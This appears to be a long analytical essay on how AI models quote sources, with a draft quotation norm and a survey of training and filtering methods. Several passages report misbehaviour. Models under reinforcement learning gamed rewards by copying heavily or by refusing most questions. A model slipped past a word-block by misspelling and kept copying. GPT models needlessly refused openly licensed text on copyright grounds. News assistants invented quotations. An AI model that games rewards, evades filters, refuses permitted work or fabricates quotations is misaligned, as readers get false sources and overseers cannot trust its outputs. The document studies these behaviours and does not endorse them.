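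Three of the models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

These models are also old now, and the newer ones in the clinical test seem to overstate less often. But Zhang and colleagues asked for two or three sentences with a quotation for each claim, while Peters and Chin-Yee asked for a summary with no quotations. Having to quote may keep a model closer to the source, but neither study tested this.

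A short quotation can fix some errors in a paraphrase, such as overgeneralising. An assistant can explain a trial in its own words and still quote "in 120 adults", so that the reader knows the result may not apply to children.

### Invented quotations in the news

News assistants have done much worse than models in controlled tests, which receive clean text and clear instructions to copy it. The assistants have to find the pages themselves.

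The EBU study tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists reviewed 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often. We can't tell whether assistants had improved by comparing the 12% with the 13% that Nieman Lab reported from the BBC's first study, because the earlier figure is a share of quotations, not answers. The BBC's own questions allow a better comparison. On those, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

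Many of the bad quotations were paraphrases with quotation marks around them. Sharon Graham, who leads the Unite trade union, had criticised "savage pay cuts" for refuse workers in Birmingham, but Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions". She never said those words, and although they mostly keep her meaning, they lose her anger. In another answer, Perplexity changed a European Parliament statement that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation" to say that they "remain unmet", which is a different claim.

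ChatGPT quoted a description of Ukraine's minerals deal as "balanced and fair" and attributed it to President Volodymyr Zelensky. The words were in the source, but Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, had said them. A simple text search would miss this mistake, so a company that checks quotations automatically needs to check the speaker as well as the words.

The assistants in this study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates may be out of date. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using the October 2025 results to argue for regulation in July 2026, so the broadcasters seem to have had no newer figures by then.

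Invented quotations can also get past professional journalists. On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code written by an AI agent. The agent had then published an attack on him. The article attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog post, but he pointed out in a statement reproduced by Techdirt that he had never written those words.

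Two days later the site retracted the article. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) called the fabricated quotations a serious failure of its standards and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site also dismissed the reporter, according to Futurism.

Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* quotes the reporter's explanation that he was working with a fever and had tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract "relevant verbatim source material". OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) also lists ChatGPT as involved.

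A model asked for exact words may not return them. But this error was unusually easy to catch, because Shambaugh's post was public and searching it for each quotation would have taken a few minutes. An inaccurate paraphrase would have been harder for an editor to catch and for Shambaugh to disprove.

### When exact words are worth their length

In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, quoted answers were on average 24 words longer than condensed ones. The extra length is justified when someone is about to act on the answer, but not when they only want to know where Elon Musk was born. Assistants also seldom get such simple facts wrong. Leaving aside problems with sources, the EBU reviewers found significant faults in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host matches at the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. If an assistant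 can quote only a few passages, it should do so on disputed or complicated subjects.

Quoting just a few exact words can prevent some distortions. "Sale and supply" would have corrected the answer about vapes, and "preparation" the one about Bardella. "Most residents" would do the same for the ferry. A 15-word limit allows all of these quotations unless the company also tells the model to reword every short phrase, as Anthropic did in one of its extracted prompts.

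Supporting a claim with several details takes more text. In the clinical test, GPT-5.4 supported about three-quarters of its claims with an average of 1.7 quotations each, typically about 25 words long. For medical, legal or financial answers, a limit of one short quotation per source would remove much of the evidence readers need.

For other requests, a paraphrase is better even when the stakes are high. Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation for a lawyer searching case documents, but paraphrase or condensed text for a patient who wants a medical record in plain language. They also suggest quoting the most important information in an answer and paraphrasing the rest. The patient could then read a simple explanation that quotes the exact dose.

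An assistant can reduce the remaining errors by choosing its evidence before it writes, as Slobodkin and colleagues' system did, because it is then less able to add details that the reader can't check. When the evidence doesn't cover the whole claim, the assistant can quote more of the source or narrow the claim. Opus 5 could have made its aspirin advice fully checkable by leaving out the 12 weeks, but the patient needs to know when to start, so the longer quotation is the better choice.

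## How the norm could be written down

An assistant should quote a medicine's starting week along with its dose, but in most news answers it can quote very little. A company that wants both behaviors has to write instructions that a model can follow and an outsider can test.

### What a limit could count

A drafter can cap the words in each quotation, the number of quotations from each source, the share of the source that is quoted, the share of the answer that is quotation, or the total quoted over a conversation. The drafter also has to decide whether close paraphrase counts. If the source is a 200-word news story, each limit below has a gap when the company uses it alone.

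| Limit | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| 14 words per quotation | Ten quotations, or 140 of the story's 200 words |
| One quotation per source | One quotation of all 200 words |
| 10% of the source | Only 20 words of this story, but 9,000 words of a 90,000-word novel |
| 20% of the answer | All 200 words, in a report of 1,000 words |
| 50 words per source in a conversation | All 200 words, over four conversations |
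| Every matching run of five or more words counts, with or without quotation marks | Every fact in the story, reworded, in the same order |

Combining limits closes most of these gaps. One 14-word quotation per source would reproduce 7% of the story. But if ten newspapers print the same agency report and the assistant treats each page as a separate source, it can again copy 140 words. The limit should therefore treat all copies of the same text as one source.

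A cap on the quoted share of an answer works badly for short answers. In the 48-word ferry answer, Maren Oakes's 12-word remark makes up 25%. An assistant with a 20% cap would have to drop the remark or add 12 words of padding. The cap is more useful for long documents, where the quoted share shows how much the assistant wrote itself.

A fixed number and a share of the source work well together, because the number restrains copying from long works and the share protects short ones. For a source of *L* words, a company could set the limit at the lower of 50 words and a quarter of the source:

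limit = min(50, *L*/4)

This gives 25 words for the 100-word ferry report, 50 for anything of 200 words or more, and three for a 12-word haiku. An assistant that has received only part of a page may not know *L*, but it can still apply the 50-word cap.

Close paraphrase is the hardest to count, because a program that looks for matching runs of words will miss an article retold sentence by sentence in new words, as in the *Comline* case. A drafter can deal with this better by telling the assistant to follow the order of the question instead of the source.

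### A rule, a standard or a default

A rule sets the limit in advance, for example at 14 words. A standard, such as "quote no more than the purpose requires", leaves the decision to whoever applies it. A default with exceptions sets a numerical limit that applies unless one of a few listed facts is present.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a mixture of all three: some hard rules that users and developers can't override, a larger set of defaults that they can, and lists of considerations for grey areas. It also offers a good test of drafting, which is whether a reader can take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader would recognise as clearly allowed or clearly forbidden, apart from some judgment calls at the margins.

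A 14-word rule easily passes this test, but OpenAI's instruction to respect creators does not. OpenAI similarly calls honesty a good value "but not a complete decision procedure".

Better models may need fewer detailed rules. OpenAI once told its models to show their work on hard calculations before answering, and says newer ones learn to do this in training. Anthropic may also have been relying on Claude's improved judgment when it removed the suggested numbers of searches from Claude's prompt. But Breunig also found places where Anthropic added detail. It expanded its definition of sensitive financial details, which now covers invoices for someone's own work but not rent payments. It also loosened a rule against bullet points and explained that formatting can feel too formal in a personal chat.

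An unnecessary search takes a few seconds, while storing someone's salary by mistake is more serious. Anthropic's changes would make sense if it trusts the model's judgment where mistakes are minor and sets explicit limits where they are serious. It seems to treat copying as serious, since the same release added the near-total ban on reproducing passages.

OpenAI also argues that intelligence can't settle a conflict of values. Publishers' losses and readers' ability to check claims are partly in such a conflict, so even a more capable model would need someone to choose how to balance them. A written default also makes the model treat similar requests alike.

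A quotation norm therefore seems best written as a default with exceptions. It can't be a default in OpenAI's usual sense, because users can change those defaults by asking, and a user who asks for a longer extract doesn't bear the publisher's loss. Users should be free to ask for fewer quotations, but only facts about the text or its use should allow longer ones.

The company also has to keep the norm in one place. *System Prompt* (alespignaNT, 2026), a user-posted copy of the extracted February 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.6, allows a short quotation in one place and rules it out in another. The Opus 4.5 prompt had the same conflict, so Anthropic apparently either didn't notice it or didn't think it was worth fixing.

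### Which exceptions to allow

The case for an exception is strongest for laws and official documents. People have to obey the exact words, and in many countries the state lets anyone copy them. The exception shouldn't cover everything printed beside the law, such as a publisher's notes. Relevance should still limit the length, because a reader gains little from 3,000 words of a statute when one section answers the question.

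Works out of copyright need no protection, but the assistant has to date the specific text it is copying. A translation of the *Iliad* published in 2015 is not free to copy, even though the original is. Open licences usually require credit and sometimes ban commercial use. The assistant also has to consider whether the person who attached the licence had the right to do so, because someone can post a song's lyrics on a blog with a Creative Commons notice without owning the rights to the song.

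A drafter could largely adopt the exception for user-supplied text in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which covers only words the user has put directly into the conversation. The drafter would also need to decide how to treat files that an agent opens on the user's computer. An article saved there can reasonably count as supplied text, since the user already has it. If the user has saved only a link, the usual limits should apply to whatever the agent finds at that address.

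The assistant may quote more than the default from a licensed source if the company attaches the permitted length to each page. The company should also tell users about the contract, so that they don't take a long extract as a sign that the source is especially good.

An exception for safety-critical wording would cover doses, allergy warnings, evacuation instructions and the serial numbers in a recall notice. OpenAI promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but its rule on creators has no matching exception. A drafter should write one explicitly, because a model may otherwise follow the rule on creators and withhold a warning. The exception should cover the warning and its conditions, but not the rest of the health magazine article it appears in.

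Short works need a stricter limit, as Anthropic seems to have recognised in the Claude 4 instructions that Willison quoted, which banned haiku by name. But some short texts should be easier to quote than the default allows. If a minister announces a policy in a 30-word post, the default limit of a quarter allows only seven words, and readers need to see all 30. Brevity alone is a poor reason to treat the post like a haiku, because people read a haiku for its wording and the post for what it commits the government to.

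### A chat answer and a research report

The default suits ordinary chat, where the reader asks one question, the answer is short, and a sentence or two of quotation is usually enough.

A long research report may draw on 40 sources. Quoting 14 words from each would total 560 words, and quoting 50 from each would total 2,000. The larger total would be only a fifth of a 10,000-word report, spread over 40 publishers. Few readers would skip one of the articles because a report quoted two of its sentences.

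The greater risk is that part of the report depends on a single source. A 1,500-word chapter could retell one newspaper investigation from start to finish and still quote only 50 words of it. A limit on quoted words per source would not prevent this. The assistant should organize such a chapter around the user's question, look for other sources, and tell the reader when one newspaper found most of the facts.

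Long reports also need more evidence than chat answers, because people save and forward them. Someone who receives one may never have seen the conversation and can't ask the assistant where a figure came from. The assistant can quote supporting sentences in notes at the end of each chapter, where they don't interrupt the text, but they should still count towards the limit.

### Text published under the user's name

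If a user publishes an assistant's text as a blog post or a speech, readers will hold the user responsible for any copying. Clickable citations may disappear when the user pastes the text elsewhere. The assistant should therefore name its sources in its sentences and not copy even short passages without marking them as quotations.

The assistant first has to recognise that the text is for publication. In the extracted Opus 4.6 instructions, Anthropic told Claude to decide when to create a file by considering whether the user would want to copy the content outside the conversation. The assistant could use the same question to decide when it has to write credits into the text.

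In the Claude 4 instructions, Anthropic applied the ban on copying "even in artifacts", which are documents and small programs that Claude creates beside the chat. A company might want looser limits for files because the user asked for a finished product, but keeping the ban is safer because a file is more likely to be shared than a chat answer.

### Code that carries a licence

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, dealt with a similar problem in its coding assistant, Copilot. In June 2022 GitHub let users block any suggestion of 150 characters or more that matched public code, ignoring spaces. By November it had concluded that blocking "doesn't address all use cases". In *Preview* (2022), it promised to show developers where similar code appeared and let them sort the matches by licence.

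Users can now choose between the two approaches in many Copilot products. Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of GitHub's public repositories. It then discards a match or shows its address and licence. According to GitHub, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

Licences matter because they impose different duties. The MIT licence lets people reuse code if they keep its copyright notice. Under GPL-3.0, anyone who distributes a program containing the code generally has to release the whole program's source code under the same terms. One copied GPL-3.0 function, however short, could therefore cause a serious problem for a company that sells closed-source software.

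A match doesn't prove copying. GitHub's sample log shows matches for FizzBuzz, a programming exercise that thousands of beginners have probably solved with almost the same lines. One match has a GPL-3.0 licence, and another has no licence that GitHub could identify. The person who published the matching code may also have copied it from someone else and attached the wrong licence.

The check has gaps too. It doesn't cover private repositories or code on other websites, and GitHub refreshes the index only every few months. For inline suggestions, Copilot doesn't check code that the user has altered. When Copilot works as an agent, it records matches in the session log, so a developer who approves the code without opening the log may miss them.

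A length limit makes less sense for code than for prose. If a function needs 12 exact lines to work, the first three are useless on their own. A 150-character threshold doesn't suit prose either, because it would miss a copy of the ferry report's sentence about the bus, which has only 116 characters. For code, the assistant should identify the licence, keep the required notice and warn the user about conditions that may not suit the project. An agent that fetched the code from a web page can do this without a matching index, because it already has the address.

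### Notes that no reader sees

In some systems, one agent reads the sources and passes notes to another, which writes the answer. No reader can use these notes in place of the source, so the main reason for a low limit on verbatim text doesn't apply. The notes add another copy, but the company running the system already made one when it fetched the page.

Paraphrase is also riskier here because errors build up. If each agent kept a claim's meaning 95% of the time, only about 86% of claims would still be accurate after three rewordings (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). If the first agent copies the passage exactly, the last agent can check its sentence against the original wording.

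Each copied passage in the notes needs quotation marks, the page's address and the time of the fetch. A writing agent that receives 60 copied words without quotation marks may take them for a colleague's summary and print them as its own. Marking also helps because quoted text has no authority to instruct the model under OpenAI's Spec, so an agent that sees a command inside a marked passage has a reason to treat it as part of the page.

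Companies publish little about how their agents handle this. Willison points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, two of its agent products. If a product lets users open the notes, what users see is output, and the ordinary limits should apply to it.

### A draft norm

The following draft combines these choices.

> Answer in your own words, in the order that suits the question. Quote when the exact wording matters, when a claim is disputed or surprising, or when someone may act on it. Use quotation marks, name the speaker and the source, and keep any qualification that changes the meaning. In one conversation, quote at most 50 words or a quarter of any text, whichever is less. Don't copy eight or more words in a row without quotation marks, except for names, titles and facts that have no other natural wording. From songs, poems and other writing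 that people read for its wording, quote only the lines you are discussing. Exceed these limits, as far as the reader needs, for laws, official documents and public statements, works out of copyright or under an open licence, text the user supplied, extracts the owner has licensed, and wording that someone's safety depends on. If the user will publish the result, credit every source in the text itself. Keep the licence with any code it covers. In notes for other agents, copy exactly and mark each passage with its source.

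The 50-word limit is based partly on the clinical test, in which GPT-5.4 quoted roughly 43 words for a typical claim. The evidence doesn't favour 50 over 40 or 60. Publishers may also lose some visits if the limit is longer, as they did with longer excerpts in the Swiss news app, though those excerpts were always the opening of the story.

The one-quarter limit matters only for texts under 200 words. It would allow three full lines of a sonnet, as the old British guideline did. From the ferry report, it would allow Oakes's remark or the sentence about the bus, but not both.

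The total covers the whole conversation so that nobody can collect a story one sentence at a time. A user could get around this by starting a new conversation, but few people would bother when they could click through to the story. The eight-word rule applies to close paraphrase without quotation marks. A lower threshold would flag too many stock phrases.

Most of the exceptions depend on something the assistant can observe, such as what kind of document it has or whether the user pasted the text in. The safety exception needs more judgment, but quoting one sentence too many from a medicine leaflet does little harm.

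### Six hard requests

OpenAI illustrates its Spec with short examples close to a difficult boundary. The six requests below could do the same for the draft.

A tenant asks for the 180-word section of a housing act that covers repairs. The assistant should reproduce all of it from the government's website. A strict 14-word limit would forbid this, though many supporters of a low limit would probably accept an exception for statutes. People who want copyright owners to decide would object only if the assistant had used a commercial publisher's annotated edition. People who hold the other two positions have no reason to object.

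Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a four-year-old. The manufacturer's leaflet gives the dose, the daily maximum and two warnings in 90 words, but its website asks AI companies not to use the page. Under the draft norm, the assistant should quote all 90 words if it has them. Supporters of owner control or a low limit would object, while those who want more quotation or judge by purpose would agree. But if the AI company's software obeys the website's request, the assistant never receives the leaflet, so an exception in its instructions can't help. It should then send the parent to the leaflet or a pharmacist instead of giving a dose from memory.

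Anthropic's Claude 4 instructions included an example in which a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" to put in a decorated page for a daughter's birthday party. Claude was to refuse and offer an original poem about an ice princess. An assistant following the draft should also refuse because it wouldn't be discussing the lines, even though the verse may well fit within both numerical limits. Someone who judges by purpose and effect could object that one printed verse at a child's party costs the songwriters nothing. That is probably true of this family, but the same request from many families would create a free supply of lyrics that other websites pay to display. Supporters of more quotation have little reason to object to the refusal, since the parent doesn't need the verse to check a claim.

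A harder case is a user who pastes in a rival website's article and asks the assistant to reword it for the user's own blog "so it doesn't look copied". The exception for supplied text would allow the rewording, but the rule on published work requires credit. The assistant should offer a short, credited summary with a link. People who judge by purpose might find even this too generous, because the user has openly asked for help hiding copying. Owners would object unless the rival had agreed. Supporters of a low word limit would have less basis for objecting, since a thorough rewording would not exceed it. Those who want more quotation would prefer a few sentences marked as quotations to a summary, so that the blog's readers could see whose work it was.

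In the code example, an agent finds a 40-line function under GPL-3.0 that would fix a bug in a company's closed product. It should tell the user about the licence and not insert the function without approval. It can then look for a version under the MIT licence or write its own from a description of what the function must do. This should satisfy supporters of owner control. Someone who judges by purpose may object if the function is so standard that any programmer would write it the same way. The draft's exception for facts without another natural wording doesn't clearly cover code. A supporter of a fixed limit would need a different limit for code, because 14 words of code may be one line or four. Quoting more text for checking doesn't help here, since the user can test the code by running it.

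The last request is for a 10,000-word report on unsafe housing. One chapter depends almost entirely on a newspaper's 6,000-word investigation, which took its reporters six months. The draft allows the assistant to quote 50 words from the investigation and use any of its facts in a new order. People holding any of the four positions could object. Supporters of a low limit would cut the quotation to 14 words. Readers who want to check the chapter would need about 630 words, one 21-word sentence for each of 30 claims. Someone who judges by effect would object that the chapter could replace the investigation for many readers, however little it quotes. The newspaper would want to be paid. The assistant can name the newspaper at the start of the chapter, link to the investigation and make clear that the newspaper's reporters found most of the facts, but readers who want only the findings may still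 never open the article.

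## How models could be trained to follow it

A written norm changes a model's answers only if the company enforces it somewhere. The company can do this in at least five places, and enforcement tends to fail differently in each.

| Place | How it works | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model reads the norm before each conversation | The model sometimes ignores it |
| Fine-tuning | The company trains the model on good answers, or on pairs of better and worse ones | The model learns a general habit and loses the exceptions |
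| Reinforcement learning | The model writes answers, and a program rewards support and penalises copying | The model finds a cheap way to score well |
| Restriction during generation | Software blocks the next word of a matching passage | The model changes a word or a space and goes on copying |
| Filter on the finished answer | A program finds copied runs, and the company rewrites or withholds the answer | The filter misses paraphrase and flags harmless names |

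### Instructions in the prompt

A system prompt is the easiest of these to change, but models don't always act on what they read about copyright. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six models would repeat, extract from, paraphrase or translate passages of 100 to 1,000 words from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation. GPT-4 Turbo refused 53% of requests to repeat a text, but only 5% of requests to extract part of one and no requests to paraphrase. Llama 3 70B refused 22% of requests to repeat, and the other four models refused 11% or fewer. Five of the six models behaved almost the same whatever copyright notice the text carried.

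The researchers treat all four tasks as potential infringement, even a request to pull out one sentence. The draft norm would allow most of these tasks if the user had supplied the text, so a low refusal rate isn't necessarily a fault. The test doesn't separate text the user pasted from text the assistant fetched, the most important distinction here.

In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 50,000 queries, showing the models the texts as images. Eleven of the twelve models struggled to recognise and respect protected text. Fine-tuning them to be more careful often made them reject any material they saw, even for legitimate tasks. The researchers' remedy, CopyGuard, is software that works without changing the model. It looks for a copyright notice or searches the web for the work's legal status, checks whether the request would redistribute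 the text, and if so adds a warning to the prompt. This suits a norm with many exceptions, because the software can look up a date that the model would otherwise have to guess.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tested direct instructions not to copy. Their benchmark, CoTaEval, has separate tests for text the model has memorised and text in its context. A method's win rate is how often its output resembles the protected text less than the output of a randomly chosen rival method does. With a news article in the context, a system prompt against copying raised the win rate from 25% to 59% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only from 16% to 28% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Neither model got noticeably worse at answering questions about the articles. Some answers still contained long copied passages. Current models probably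 follow such instructions better than Llama 2, which came out in 2023.

### Quote-Tuning

A company can also train the habit into the model. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Verifiable by Design* with a method called Quote-Tuning, which makes a model repeat more of the Wikipedia text it has memorised. They score an answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that also appear in Wikipedia:

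score = sequences found in Wikipedia / all sequences in the answer

The model writes several answers to each question. A program then picks two of similar length, one of which scores clearly higher, and the researchers train the model to prefer that one. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss for a question *x*, a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)] − β log [π(*b*|*x*) / π₀(*b*|*x*)] )

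Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability for the original model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model, and nobody has to rate the answers by hand.

The researchers used 20,000 real Google questions. Llama 2 7B's average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on new questions of the same kind, and from 26.8% to 41.4% on questions from a Reddit forum. In a separate experiment, the score for continuing Wikipedia passages rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. Copying a reliable source also improved accuracy somewhat. When asked who had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball, the original model named LeBron James, while the retrained one correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and gave his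 total of six. On a test of common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%.

Quote-Tuning's score doesn't depend on quotation marks or credit, so the method doesn't teach quotation in the sense of the draft norm. Because 25 characters is only about five words, many short fragments can also score as high as one complete sentence. A company that wanted checkable quotations would have to score only those that the model marks, attributes and copies exactly.

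### ParaPO

In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) use the same loss to train a model in the opposite direction. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the original. They used the 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely as the rejected answers, and paraphrases of those passages by a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, as the preferred answers.

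On the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, the share of book extracts that the model continued nearly word for word fell from 15.6% to 1.6%. But the model also largely stopped producing quotations that people wanted. When asked for the openings of public-domain books and poems by title, it got only 1.5% roughly right, down from 26.5%.

They then tried to make copying switchable by adding a line to the system prompt that read either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No". When it was "Yes", they swapped the preferred and rejected texts. They also mixed in ordinary training examples to preserve the model's other skills. The table gives results for Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama that already follows instructions.

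| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web extracts copied | Overlap in creative writing | Requested quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| ParaPO | 15.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| ParaPO with the switch at "Yes" | 16.1% | 8.6% | 27.5% |
| ParaPO with the switch at "No" | 7.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |

The switch restored the wanted quotations, but turning copying off also made the model worse at following instructions, lowering its score on one test from 78.2 to 71.9. A company that trains only the general rule against copying can therefore expect to lose the exceptions, so it needs examples of both.

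### From memorised text to a fetched page

Quote-Tuning and ParaPO both change what a model does with memorised text, but neither paper tests a model that has the source text in its context. ParaPO may not work as well in that case. When the researchers trained on random web passages instead of memorised ones, copying from books fell only to 12.6%. The training seems to work by making familiar passages less likely, and a news story published this morning isn't familiar to the model.

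The same training method should work here. A company could put pages in the context, have the model write several answers, and prefer the one that best follows the norm. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes a runtime method of this kind that encourages copying. With only 365 training examples, it improved results by 12.2–24.5% on FaithEval, a test of faithfulness to supplied text. For the draft norm, some pairs of answers would have to favor quoting and others rewording. The preferred answer would quote the statute for the tenant and reword the news story for the reader who asks about a ferry.

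### Blocking words while the model writes

Software can also intervene before each word appears. MemFree, one of the methods in CoTaEval, checks whether the model's next token would complete a sequence from a protected text and, if so, substitutes the next most likely token. With news articles in the context, MemFree raised the larger Llama 2's win rate from 16% to 63% but lowered its score on questions about the articles from 59.5 to 51.4. Wei and colleagues found that the model often produced a misspelling or an extra space, which avoided the block, and then went on copying.

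This causes a misquotation when it happens inside quotation marks. Suppose the software blocks any run of eight words from the ferry report. The model starts quoting Maren Oakes's remark, "We cannot keep paying for a boat", and the software rejects the eighth word, "that". The model writes "which" instead and finishes the sentence as she said it. The longest copied run is seven words, so the answer passes, but Oakes didn't say "which". The software should therefore exempt marked quotations from the block and count their words separately.

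Cruder methods do more harm to a model's ability to answer questions about the text. Adding random noise to the model's choice of words gave the larger Llama 2 a win rate of 69%, but its score on questions about the articles fell to 12.0. Another method, R-CAD, works only on memorised text. It retrieves the protected passage and steers the model away from whatever that passage makes more likely, including the facts. When it retrieved the article a question was about, the model's score fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

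He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, offer a more careful restriction. They run two models side by side, a capable one that may have memorised protected books and a small one that has seen only openly licensed text. Each next token comes from a blend of the two:

*p* ∝ *p*(small)^*w* × *p*(capable)^(1−*w*)

The weight *w* rises when the blend would otherwise differ too much from the small model, since strong disagreement between the two models suggests memorised text. A fixed budget limits the total divergence over the answer. In tests on 16 novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, and with one pair it took 1.1 times as long.

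The guarantee is much weaker for a fetched page. If both models have the page in their context, the small one can copy it too, so staying close to it no longer prevents copying. If only the capable model has the page, the budget also restricts the facts that model can report.

### Rewriting the finished answer

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, which checks the model's finished answer against a Bloom filter, a compact index of protected text. The index never misses a sequence it contains, but it occasionally reports a false match. The program points out the copied runs to a model, which rewrites the answer, and then checks again. If a copied run longer than the limit remains after several rounds, the system can decline to answer.

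The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to memorise newspaper articles, then gave it the start of each one. About 20% of its continuations contained a copied run of more than 100 characters. BloomScrub reduced that to 0.1% or less. When the limit was 50 characters, 10.9% of answers for one set of articles and 5.6% for the other still exceeded it after rewriting, and the system withheld them. Some of the remaining runs were long names, such as "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62 characters and no acceptable paraphrase. Rewriting also reduced accuracy slightly. On CNN articles, the average faithfulness rating fell from 2.8 to 2.5 out of 5.

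This test again used memorised text, but the method should be easier to apply at runtime, because the company can compare the answer directly with the few pages it fetched. The company would have to exempt names and permitted quotations, and check that rewriting left the quotations intact. Like any check for matching runs of words, the method would miss close paraphrase, and the rewriting step may produce more of it.

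### Rewarding support without rewarding copying

Reinforcement learning lets a model try many answers and reinforces those that score well. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that one obvious score, the share of sentences that the sources support, rewards copying. With sources in the context, sentences that the model Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so it could raise its score by copying a larger share of its sentences.

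| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Copied words | Average length in words | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward for support, minus a copying penalty | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The penalty stopped most of the copying, but the model refused nearly two-thirds of the questions. Many of its other sentences were uninformative, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The effect on refusals depends on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of penalty raised refusals only from 4.7% to 7.0% on average across five sets of questions.

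The researchers' solution scores each sentence separately, giving credit only if less than half of it is copied, it adds something beyond the question, and the sources support it. On Qwen3.5-9B, the share of the model's own sentences that were unsupported fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, and refusals fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. But a sentence consisting mostly of Oakes's exact words would get no credit, the same as an invented one, so this reward would train models not to use the quotations that the draft norm calls for. It also discourages refusals that readers need, such as when the sources don't contain the answer.

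Penalties can produce the behaviour they target. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a system with separate penalties for echoing text, repetition and other faults. The combined penalties outweighed the rewards for good writing, and the model settled on echoing simple text as the safest strategy. The paper recommends keeping the combined penalties below half of the typical positive reward.

### A reward for the draft norm

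A simple reward could add a score for correctness, *C*, to a score for support from the sources, *S*, and subtract a penalty for each copied word, *W*:

reward = *C* + *S* − λ*W*

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the penalty per word. In this example, *W* counts the words in every run of eight or more that matches the source. The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern in Pham and colleagues' results, in which a model's own sentences are supported less often than copied ones and a refusal can't be unsupported.

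| Request and answer | *C* | *S* | *W* | Reward at λ = 0.001 | Reward at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the ferry closing? The full report | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| The same question, answered in new words with Oakes's remark | 1.0 | 0.9 | 12 | 1.89 | 1.78 |
| What did Oakes say? Her exact words | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 | 1.99 | 1.88 |
| Her words with "which" for "that" | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
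| A close paraphrase of her words | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Print the section on repairs. The full 180 words | 1.0 | 1.0 | 180 | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| A refusal to print it | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the lower penalty, copying the whole ferry report scores slightly higher than a good answer. At the higher one, the altered quotation and the close paraphrase both score higher than Oakes's real words, and refusing to print a public law scores five times as high as printing it. A penalty of 0.002 would rank all these answers correctly, but printing a 600-word section of the same law would score 0.80, again lower than refusing.

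Needless refusals of this sort already happen. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT models sometimes cited copyright when they declined to repeat openly licensed Wikipedia text.

A better formula would leave permitted copying unpunished:

reward = *C* × *S* × *Q* − λ × max(0, *W* − *A*)

*Q* is 1 if every quotation is exact and attributed to the right speaker, and 0 otherwise. *A* is the number of quoted words that the draft norm allows, which is 25 for the ferry report and the length of the whole section for the law. Unmarked runs of eight or more words get no allowance. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) uses a similar threshold for length, where an answer can run five words over before it is penalized.

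At λ = 0.01, the full ferry report now scores 0.25 and the answer in new words scores 0.90. Oakes's exact words score 1.00, the close paraphrase 0.90 and the altered quotation 0. Printing the law scores 1.00 and refusing scores 0. Any λ above about 0.0013 ranks the answers in the same order, so the company no longer has to find an exact penalty. But it does need to give full marks for correctness when a refusal is the right answer, as with the song verse for the birthday page, or when the sources don't answer the question.

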